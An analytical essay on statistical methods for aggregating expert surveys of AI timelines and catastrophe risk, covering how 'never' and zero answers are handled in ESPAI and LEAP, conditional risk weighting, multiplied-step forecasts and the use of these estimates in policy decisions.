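In the 2023 ESPAI survey, respondents who got the version with fixed probabilities were asked for a number of years. Some typed "never" or "infinity" instead, and Grace and colleagues changed these answers to 100,000,000 years. They report that their analysis was insensitive to the size of this number, which follows from how they combined the answers.

They first fitted a gamma distribution, a curve for waiting times with adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three answers. For each person, they used the curve that minimized the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the stated ones. Then they averaged the curves year by year.

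A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 20 years, and type "never" for 90%, which the analysts coded as 100 million years. A gamma curve with the same chance of arrival every year matches the first two answers almost exactly. It reaches 100% long before year 100 million, so it misses the third answer by 10 percentage points, a squared gap of 0.01. A curve that passed through 50% at 20 years and 90% at 100 million years would be so flat that it gave about 47% within 3 years, where the respondent said 10%. That squared gap is 0.13, so the program selects the first curve. It would also do so if the analysts had coded "never" as a billion years, because the first curve would still miss by only 10 points.

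The fit therefore doesn't reflect the number or the respondent's doubt. The chosen curve reaches 97% after 100 years, although this person said the probability would never reach 90%.

The distortion had little effect in this survey because very few people seem to have typed "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey, reports the average answers, which can be used to work out roughly how many did. About 857 people answered the fixed-probabilities version of the question for HLMI, and about 387 answered it for "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

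| Question | Median answer (years) | Mean answer (years) | Answers of 100 million that would produce this mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 | 41 | 0 |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 | 1,310 | 0 |
| HLMI, 90% | 50 | 457,000 | 4 |
| Full automation, 10% | 40 | 508,000 | 2 |
| Full automation, 50% | 70 | 784,000 | 3 |
| Full automation, 90% | 100 | 1,010,000 | 4 |

The last column is inferred, but the large means all correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of "never" answers, which would be unlikely if something else had caused them. Four people out of 857 therefore moved the mean for HLMI from near the other answers to 457,000 years. Coding "never" as a billion years would have made it about 4.6 million. In the averaged curves, which also include the people who answered for fixed years, the same four can shift the probability for any year by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

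In ESPAI, 4 out of 857 (0.5%) wrote "never" for the 90% level, whereas 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for the same level. ESPAI's definition of HLMI is more demanding, which should make "never" more common. Differences between the groups and the ten years of progress between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but the simplest explanation is that people tick a "never" box much more readily than they type the word into a space meant for a number. If that's right, some of ESPAI's dates came from people who would have preferred not to give one.

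In the version with fixed years, respondents gave the probability of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years, and at least 15% answered 0% even for 50 years. They may have meant "never" or "in the 2100s". A curve that starts to rise in 2080 and one that starts to rise in the year 10,000 both fit three zeros perfectly. The survey's published date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2116, more than 40 years after the last year these respondents considered, so that date depends partly on curves that their answers do not determine.

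### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski wanted to know how much such choices affected the 2023 results. He distinguished "vertical" methods, which combine people's probabilities for a given year, from "horizontal" ones, which combine their years for a given probability. He found most of the possible formulas unusable.

The geometric mean of odds failed because in nearly every year some of the fitted curves were at 0% or 100%, or so close that a computer stored them as 0% or 100%. Rounding also introduced a bias. Computers can store 10⁻¹⁸, but they round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so very confident believers counted as certain while equally confident sceptics did not. Better software could fix these rounding problems, but not the answers of 0% or 100% that many respondents typed themselves.

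Averaging years also failed. Waits can't be shorter than zero but have no upper limit, so the largest answers determine the mean, as the table above shows. Adamczewski found similar problems with the geometric mean of years. That left him with the median and the arithmetic mean of probabilities, which Grace and colleagues had used.

The median gives the same curve whether we take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but hadn't proved it. For an odd number of forecasters, the proof is short. The median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the forecasters give at least 50% by 2050. Those forecasters' own 50% years are 2050 or earlier, so the median 50% year is too. The same argument works for any other year and probability. It also works when some forecasters answer "never", provided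 "never" ranks after every year.

His rerun of the earlier method and his preferred version give these dates:

| Question and formula | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The third row also reflects his decision to merge the two questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using the median. But he found the same pattern within each question. The median curve starts below the mean, overtakes it later and climbs more steeply. For full automation in 2080 and 2100, the respondents' curves cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2500 most are close to 100%, but a substantial minority are still low enough to keep the mean from reaching 80% until 2843.

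The forecasters who answer "never" are in that minority, and the median does not reflect their views. If 49% of a panel answered "never" and the other 51% were certain of arrival by 2050, the median probability for 2050 would be 100% and the mean would be 51%. The mean therefore seems the better headline figure for a survey in which "never" is a serious answer. Adamczewski chose the median because it is the same in both directions, but he rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

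He found one way to use the geometric mean of odds, which was to clip the extreme probabilities. He rejected this method for headline results because they depend so much on the choice of limits, but he used it to understand how the arithmetic mean behaved. For both questions, the arithmetic mean was roughly equal to the geometric mean of odds with probabilities clipped at about 10% and 90%.

Five invented forecasts for some year, 0, 5, 30, 60 and 90%, show how this can happen. Their arithmetic mean is 37%. Their geometric mean of odds is also 37% if forecasts are limited to between 10% and 90%, but it falls to 24% with limits of 1% and 99%, and to 17% with limits of 0.1% and 99.9%. Adamczewski considers a limit of 10% extreme because the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates, so those probabilities can hardly be too close to 0 or 100% to trust.

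His comparison is a good reason not to treat the arithmetic mean as neutral, but it applies only to forecasts that spread across the whole scale. If every forecast is below 10%, as many forecasts of extinction are, a limit of 10% would raise them all to 10%, while their arithmetic mean would stay below 10%.

Adamczewski also criticised the gamma curves because, with two adjustable numbers, they can match two answers exactly but not always three. The worst fits matched two answers but missed the one for 10% or 90%. Where one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The coded "never" answers are an extreme case of this problem. He recommends measuring the gaps between the curve and the answers with a logarithmic penalty, which is heavy for false certainty, or using flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Either change made very little difference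 to the combined result.

With a logarithmic penalty, the number used to code "never" would affect the fitted curve. One respondent answered 3 years, 20 years and "never", which was coded as year 100,000,000. A curve that ignores the third answer would incur a penalty of about 350,000 at that year, so the program would have to bend the curve towards a number that the analysts made up. Anyone who uses a logarithmic penalty should give "never" its own term in the formula instead of coding it as a year.

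### The surveys since 2023

In the eighth wave of LEAP, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking two questions. Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it happened. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

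The median expert gave an 80% probability. On the assumption that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives the overall forecast:

| Year | Chance by then if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
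| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall forecast therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The institute's heading contains the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a hurried reader will take to mean a 50% chance by 2050, although the forecast gives 40%.

These products are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions. The median date also gives every panelist the same influence, however unlikely they think AGI is. Suppose one panelist gives AGI a 90% chance and a conditional date of 2040, and another gives it a 10% chance and a conditional date of 2090. The midpoint of the dates is 2065. But in the average of their curves, nine tenths of the probability of AGI comes from the first panelist, so the pooled date should be close to 2040. An analyst who has the individual answers should weight each conditional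 date by that panelist's probability of the event.

The question has no separate answer for "never", so the remaining 20% is not π. It includes people who expect AGI in the 22nd century as well as people who think it impossible, and it may include some who expect the technology to exist while the panel is still arguing about it. But a panelist who thinks no machine can truly be intelligent could still give a high probability, because the question is about what most of the panel will say.

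AI Impacts has published the results of the 2024 ESPAI survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts repeats almost all of its questions in each survey, so sceptics probably still had to type "never" into a field meant for a number. If so, a change in the dates would not show whether fewer researchers now think the milestone impossible.

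### Reporting π beside the date

A published date should come with the probability that the event never happens. For Ana, this means writing "a 30% chance of never; if it happens, a median of 2040; overall, a 35% chance by 2040". Any two of these numbers determine the third, but readers shouldn't have to do the arithmetic, and they need the last one to compare her forecast with that of someone whose π is different.

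The mean of π shows where a group's averaged curve levels off, and the median shows what a typical member thinks. The two can differ widely when a few members are certain. The report should also state the horizon, since "not before 2100" and "not at any date" are different claims. LEAP could separate them by also asking forecasters how likely it is that AGI will ever exist. If the median answer were 95%, for example, roughly 15 of the missing 20 percentage points would belong to later centuries and 5 to "never".

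## Reporting risk on the condition that advanced AI arrives

Survey organisers can split a forecast of harm the way LEAP split its forecast of dates. They first ask how likely AGI is, then how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives. Ben can answer 0% to the first question, but to answer the second he has to suppose something he has ruled out. The usual definition of conditional probability gives him no answer, because it requires dividing zero by zero.

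Many forms require a number anyway, and Ben may type one. An analyst then has to work out what he meant by it and how much weight to give it.

### What Ben's answer could mean

The philosopher Karl Popper treated conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. On his approach, the probability of AGI and catastrophe together must still equal the probability of catastrophe given AGI times the probability of AGI. If Ben gives AGI a probability of zero, both sides are zero whatever probability he gives to catastrophe given AGI. He can therefore say "30% if it arrives" without contradicting himself. Similarly, the dart has zero probability of hitting the central line, but if it does hit the line, it has an even chance of landing on the line's upper half.

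This only works if Ben thinks AGI is conceivable. In Popper's system, every claim has a probability of 1 given a contradiction. If Ben thinks a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms, he would have to say AGI is certain to cause a catastrophe and also certain not to.

Ben might also imagine AGI while keeping his theory. Suppose he believes that real intelligence requires a soul. He might reason that a machine with a soul would have a conscience, and put the risk at 1%. But if he learned that AGI had arrived, he would probably decide that his theory was wrong and that he knew very little about such machines, and he might say 20%. Both are honest answers to "What if AGI existed?" The analyst needs the 20%, because if AGI does arrive, Ben's theory is false. The analyst can ask for it directly on the form: "Suppose you learn in 2060 that AGI exists. How likely would you then think it that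 AI causes a catastrophe?"

Or Ben may refuse to answer. The model questionnaire lets people skip the question so that a refusal is recorded as a missing answer. If a form requires an answer, he may enter 0% because he expects no AGI and therefore no catastrophe from it, but that answers the unconditional question instead of the conditional one.

Sceptics will find some conditions easier to accept than others. Someone who believes that machines can never truly think can still imagine a machine passing a set of tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a condition of this kind in a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. It asked them to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to say how likely it is that AI progress then becomes more than three times as fast.

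### Weighting each answer by the chance of AGI

Suppose Emil gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Ana's figures are 50% and 10%. Ben gives AGI a 0% chance of arriving and leaves the conditional question blank.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI | Risk if AGI arrives | Chance of AGI and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 90% | 20% | 18% |
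| Ana | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Ben | 0% | none given | 0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 46.7% | | 7.7% |

Ben's last entry is zero whatever risk he would have given, so the analyst can average the last column without knowing his answer. The pooled risk if AGI arrives is the pooled chance of both divided by the pooled chance of AGI, or 7.7%/46.7% = 16.4%.

The same calculation works for any number of people. Let *a*ᵢ be forecaster *i*'s probability of AGI and *h*ᵢ the same person's probability of catastrophe given AGI. With *n* forecasters, the mean probability of both is (*a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ)/*n*, and the mean probability of AGI is (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)/*n*. Dividing one by the other cancels the *n*:

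pooled risk given AGI = (*a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ)/(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ).

This is an average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by each person's probability of AGI. Emil's weight is 64% (0.9/1.4), Ana's is 36% and Ben's is zero.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. An analyst who trusted all three equally and then saw AGI arrive would weight each person in proportion to the probability they had given it. Emil had given it 90%, Ana 50% and Ben 0%, so their weights would become 64%, 36% and 0%.

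Other ways of handling Ben give quite different results:

| Treatment of Ben | Chance of AGI | Risk if AGI arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight everyone by their chance of AGI | 46.7% | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Take a plain mean of the two conditional answers | 46.7% | 15% | 7.0% |
| Make Ben enter 0% and take a plain mean of all three | 46.7% | 10% | 4.7% |
| Leave Ben out entirely | 70% | 16.4% | 11.5% |

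The third row counts Ben's disbelief in AGI twice. His disbelief rightly lowers the chance of AGI from 70% to 46.7%, but it also lowers the estimate of how dangerous AGI would be, about which he gave no opinion. The product is 4.7%, about three fifths of the correct average.

Unlike the geometric mean of odds, this weighted average hardly depends on whether Ben's zero is exact. If he meant a 1% chance of AGI with a 30% risk, the pooled conditional risk would be 16.5% instead of 16.4%. It also doesn't depend on how many people like Ben join the panel. With five more such people, the mean chance of AGI would drop from 46.7% to 17.5% and the overall risk from 7.7% to 2.9%, but the risk given AGI would still be 16.4%. Analysts who think the number of sceptics on a panel is an accident of recruitment can therefore use the conditional figure unchanged, and choose their own weight for the impossibility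 theory when they estimate the chance of AGI.

A reasonable objection is that thinking AGI is likely doesn't make anyone an authority on its dangers. Emil may be an enthusiast who has barely thought about safety, while Ana has studied it for years, yet his answer counts almost twice as much as hers. If the analyst has independent reasons to trust Ana more on this question, a plain mean or different weights may give a better estimate of the conditional risk. But the product will no longer equal the average of the three overall forecasts, and the analyst should say so.

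Applying the geometric mean of odds to the whole set of outcomes at once (no AGI, AGI with a catastrophe, AGI without one) gives each conditional forecast equal weight, however unlikely the forecaster thinks AGI is. Emil's conditional odds of 1/4 and Ana's of 1/9 combine to odds of 1/6, or a probability of 14.3%. The analyst has to leave Ben out, because his zeros would rule out both outcomes with AGI.

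### Why ESPAI's results are in an unexpected order

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its overall long-run impact on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without being told to assume HLMI.

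| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

If HLMI makes a catastrophe more likely, assuming that it will exist should raise the estimates. But the question that makes this assumption has the lowest mean. It also has the lowest share of respondents who gave at least 10%, at 38%, against 41% to 51% for the other three questions.

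The assumption probably made little difference, because very few of these researchers think HLMI will never exist. Other differences in wording could easily have had a larger effect. People who are unsure of a probability tend to start from an even split, which is 20% each for five outcomes but 50% for a single event that either happens or doesn't. This alone could raise the means for the extinction questions.

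The questions also describe different events. A respondent who expects machines to take charge and treat people kindly might call this permanent disempowerment but not an extremely bad outcome. "Future AI advances" can include systems weaker than HLMI, such as a program that helps terrorists design a virus.

The question about control shows how much wording can matter. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its mean estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher and its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but chance would seldom produce a gap this large (about 2.7 standard errors). Mentioning a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Some respondents may even have read the question as conditional and estimated how likely extinction is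 if people can't control advanced AI.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome dropped from 14% to 9%, but the means for the two extinction questions asked in both surveys changed by about one percentage point or less. If researchers had become a third less worried about HLMI, their answers about extinction should have dropped noticeably too, although fewer than 170 people answered each of those questions in 2022. Comparing the conditional 9% with the unconditional 16.2% is not a sound way to estimate how likely researchers think HLMI is.

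People who reject HLMI also had no way to say so when answering the impact question. Someone like Ben had to spread 100% over the effects of a machine he considers impossible, and might well have put it all on "neutral". Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. The other 36% gave zero to at least one of them, and we can't tell from the data how many did so because they reject the premise.

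### A survey that asks for all the parts

Researchers can avoid these problems by asking the same people about the same event, in the same format, with and without the condition. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this design for the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast growth, employment and inequality without assuming any scenario, and again under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated how likely each scenario was. Economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year under rapid progress, while the median forecast without an assumed scenario was 2.5%.

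With all these answers, an analyst can find out where people disagree. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they had different views of how fast AI will progress. The same analysis of catastrophic risk would show whether optimists mostly doubt that AGI will arrive or mostly doubt that it would be dangerous, which can't be determined from a single forecast of 0%.

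Analysts can also check the answers for consistency, since the unconditional forecast should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probabilities of the scenarios. The two may differ because people can misunderstand "unconditional". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, respondents gave their unconditional forecasts "assuming their current beliefs about the rate of AI progress". A hurried reader might take that as an instruction to assume the most likely scenario. Suppose Ana gives slow progress a 60% chance with a 1% risk, and rapid progress a 40% chance with a 10% risk. Her unconditional forecast should be 4.6%, but if she considers only the more likely scenario, she will answer 1%.

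### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

LEAP used similar scenarios for catastrophic risk in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress by 2030 is slow | If it is rapid | Ratio |
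|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. AGI could still arrive after slow progress to 2030, since 70 years of the forecast remain. The 2% therefore includes catastrophes from AGI built in, say, 2060, and shouldn't be used as an estimate of the risk in a world where AGI is impossible.

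The fivefold ratio also does not show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five, because the two scenarios may differ in other ways that forecasters took into account, such as how strictly governments regulate AI. But the written explanations support some causal effect. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

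The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which the median expert put at 15% under rapid progress. The institute calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median ratio was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Calculating the ratio for each person before taking the median is good practice, because the ratio of two medians may not match any panelist's ratio.

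To combine the 2% and the 10% into an overall risk, an analyst needs the probability of each scenario and the risk under moderate progress. The institute's economic study gives rough probabilities. Its AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 62%, which leaves 38% for slow progress. Slow progress contributes 0.38 × 2%, or about 0.8 percentage points, to the risk by 2100. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the other 62% contributes between 1.2 and 6.2 points. The total is between 2% and 7%, and a published figure for moderate progress would narrow that range.

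The probability of a condition needs as much care as the conditional forecast. LEAP's first full report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But as a forum post by titotal explains, the survey had asked for a forecast of a vote share, the percentage of LEAP panelists who would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

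The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored this question by squared error, for which the best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, it would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. A panelist with the same expectations about the vote who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance. Multiplied by the 10% risk, that contributes 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. Few panelists can have done this calculation, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with a plain probability. The institute corrected its wording, but nobody can now recover what each person meant. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the panel's vote for scoring.

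People can reject even the slow scenario, in which AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person about a day, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post put the chance of AI having such abilities by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. LEAP told panelists to choose the scenario that fitted best, so people who expected less than slow progress had to count it as slow. A fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have let an analyst separate these people from those who expected the slow scenario.

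### Forecasts multiplied from several steps

Some forecasters divide the path to AGI or catastrophe into many conditions and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They gave each of these steps a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed:

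| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
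| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The result is also very sensitive to small changes repeated at every step. Ten steps at 58% give the same 0.4%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%.

They name two mistakes that could make such a product too low. A forecaster might leave out other routes to the same result, or give each step its ordinary probability instead of its probability assuming the earlier steps succeeded. They believe they have avoided both. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, but would also face a higher risk of war.

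A forecaster who thinks AGI may be impossible can easily make the second mistake. Suppose Emil thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is impossible, and that if it is possible, each of six steps has a 90% chance. His forecast should be 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or 27%. If he instead lowers every step to 45% because of his doubt, he gets 0.45⁶, or 0.8%. This counts the same doubt six times and reduces the forecast by a factor of 32. To prevent this, the form should have a single step for whether AGI is possible, and forecasters should be told to assume that it is in every later step.

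A single zero makes the whole product zero, so somebody who is certain that nobody will ever build cheap, capable robots gets 0% for the ten steps, even if they give every other step 99%. This is correct if the event requires such robots. AI that does nearly all human work requires them, but a catastrophe may not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a system designing something lethal would have to do it only once, so its cost per hour would be irrelevant. Multiplying their 0.4% by the risk given AGI would leave such cases out of the total risk from AI. Before accepting a zero for a step, an analyst should ask whether the harm could happen without that step and, if so, add the risk from the other routes separately.

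### When answers to different steps go together

Combining a group's answers to several steps is also difficult. In 2022 a health economist adapted a six-step model by philosopher Joe Carlsmith to estimate the chance that AI escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity, assuming AGI exists. The steps included whether people will have strong incentives to build such systems, whether they will be hard to make safe, and whether a misbehaving system could grow powerful enough to disempower everyone.

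Forty-two people from three online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each of the six steps. The economist's program then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, it picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. The artificial forecasts had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of 9.6%.

The economist replaced answers of 0% with 1% and 100% with 99%, assuming that nobody really meant them. Without this clipping, any artificial forecast containing a zero would have multiplied out to zero, and even one such forecast among the 5,000 would have made the geometric mean of odds 0%. The arithmetic mean would have dropped only slightly. Because the clipping lowered 100% to 99%, it oddly treated an answer of 99.9% as more certain than an answer of 100%.

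The essay presented the artificial forecasts as worlds we might be living in, most of them fairly safe and a few very dangerous. A critic pointed out that this conflicts with an overall risk of 1.6%. If there is a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%, those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean, which is 9.6% on the essay's interpretation. The economist replied that either mean was defensible and that the spread of risks mattered more than any single number. But the overall probability can't be 1.6% if the worlds have the probabilities the essay gives them, even though the spread may well be useful.

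The more serious objection is that mixing answers at random assumes a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose one person gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, and the mean of the two is 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 54.5% for each step and 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, for the product. Most of the mixed forecasts combine answers from both people, and so represent an opinion that neither holds. If the two disagree because of one underlying belief, such as how controllable machines are, the mixture hides the source of their disagreement.

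The 42 respondents did show some of this pattern. When the economist multiplied each person's own six answers, both averages were higher:

| Method of averaging | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Missing answers may account for part of the difference. The economist considered an error of this size tolerable when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. But the two choices together raise the result elevenfold, from 1.6% to 17.3%, using the same answers from the same 42 people. When asked directly, nearly all of them put the overall risk above 1.6%. Leaving out the most extreme answers raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%, so the low figure also depended on a few people.

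The formula for weighting by the chance of AGI also works for a chain of steps. When pooling a later step, an analyst should weight each person's answer by the probability they gave to all the earlier steps succeeding. In the example with 10% and 99%, the pooled probability of the first step is 54.5%. The weights for the second step are 0.10 and 0.99, which gives 91%, and the third step comes to 98%. Multiplying the pooled probabilities of all six steps gives the correct 47%. This weighting makes sense because, if the first few steps succeed, the person who expected them to fail was probably wrong about something that affects the later ones too. Someone who gives a step zero probability gets no weight on any later step, and everyone else's answers still count.

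The simplest method is to multiply each person's answers together and then take the arithmetic mean of the products. This keeps each person's related answers together, and a zero at one step affects only the forecast of the person who gave it. Everyone must answer every step, except that a person who gives one step a probability of zero can leave the later ones blank.

A chain covers only one sequence of events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a more flexible structure. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. They arranged the resulting 75 questions in simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event depends on the outcomes of others. Such a network can include the risk that remains if a step doesn't happen, so giving that step zero probability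 rules out one branch without making the whole forecast zero.

### A template for publication

A report on conditional risk should give the chance of the condition, the risk if it is met, and the product of the two. It should also include the number of people who ruled the condition out and the number who left the conditional question blank. The product covers only catastrophes that follow AGI, so calculating the total risk also requires an estimate of the risk without AGI.

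Ben can estimate the risk without AGI, and his estimate gets the most weight. Each person's estimate is weighted in proportion to their probability that AGI doesn't arrive, which is 10% for Emil, 50% for Ana and 100% for Ben, so Ben gets 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the weight. The average of those three probabilities is 0.533. If all three people put the risk without AGI at 1%, it adds 0.533 × 1%, or about 0.5 percentage points, to the total risk.

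| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| The condition, with its definition and date | AGI, as the form defines it, by 2100 |
| Mean probability of the condition, with everyone included | 46.7% |
| People who gave the condition exactly 0% | 1 of 3 |
| People who gave no conditional forecast | 1 of 3 |
| Risk if the condition is met, weighted by each person's probability of it | 16.4% |
| Product of the condition's probability and the conditional risk | 7.7% |
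| Addition from catastrophes without AGI | 0.5% |
| Total | 8.2% |

The analyst should calculate the product from unrounded figures. Multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the individual products. The median chance of AGI here is 50% and the median of the two conditional answers is 15%, so multiplying them gives 7.5%. But the three people's own products are 18%, 5% and 0%, with a median of 5%. An analyst who prefers medians should therefore publish the median of the individual products as a separate figure.

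For this panel, the published text might read: "Three forecasters gave AGI by 2100 a mean probability of 46.7%, and one of them considered it impossible. If AGI arrives, the pooled risk of catastrophe is 16.4%. This is the average of the two forecasters who answered, weighted by the probability each gave to AGI. The probability that AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows is therefore 7.7%. Catastrophes without AGI add 0.5 percentage points, for a total risk of 8.2%."

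## Using the combined estimate in a decision

Sometimes every reasonable treatment of Ben's zero would lead a government to respond to the risk estimate in the same way, so the analyst doesn't need to choose between treatments. In other cases, the government's response depends on which treatment the analyst uses.

### When the theory changes the choice

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of £1,000 billion, and a safety programme that costs £3 billion would cut the risk by a twentieth. If the risk is 10%, the expected loss is £100 billion and the programme reduces it by £5 billion. If AGI is impossible, and no catastrophe can happen without it, the programme saves nothing. With a weight of *w* on the impossibility theory, the expected benefit is therefore £5(1 − *w*) billion.

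| Weight on the theory (*w*) | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | −1 |

The programme is worth its cost as long as *w* is below 40%. Someone who gives the theory 1% and someone who gives it 20% disagree about the risk, but both should approve the programme. If the government instead used a geometric mean of odds that included Ben's zero, it would estimate the benefit as zero and reject the programme however little it cost.

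The threshold depends on the programme's ratio of benefit to cost if the theory is false. If that ratio is *R*, the programme is worthwhile as long as *w* is below 1 − 1/*R*. Here *R* is 5/3, so the threshold is 40%. It would be 90% if *R* were 10, and 99% if *R* were 100. An impossibility theory therefore matters most for programmes that would be only just worthwhile if the theory were false.

### Costs that arise only if AGI arrives

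Now suppose the government considers a rule that anyone who builds AGI must wait a year before releasing it. The delay causes a loss of 3, because new medicines and other benefits come later, and it again cuts the risk by a twentieth. If AGI is impossible, the rule has no effect. Assume for simplicity that AGI arrives if the theory is false. The expected benefit is 5(1 − *w*) and the expected loss is 3(1 − *w*), so the net benefit is 2(1 − *w*). This is positive for every *w* below 100% and zero at 100%, so even Ben, who is certain of his theory, expects to lose nothing by agreeing to the rule.

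If AGI might also fail to arrive for other reasons, the probability that it arrives cancels in the same way. The rule is worth adopting if 1,000 × *h*/20 is more than 3, where *h* is the risk given that AGI arrives, so *h* must exceed 6%. In the earlier example with Emil, Ana and Ben, adding five more people like Ben cut the overall risk from 7.7% to 2.9% but left the risk given AGI at 16.4%. A government that compared 2.9% with the 6% threshold would reject the rule because of people who had said nothing about how dangerous AGI would be.

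Many policies have both kinds of cost. An inspectorate might cost 1 to set up now and another 2 if AGI arrives. Its net benefit is (5 − 2)(1 − *w*) − 1, which is positive when *w* is below 67%.

| Decision | When the cost arises | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for safety research now | Whether or not AGI arrives | Unconditional risk |
| Divide a budget between AI and pandemics | Whether or not AGI arrives | Unconditional risk |
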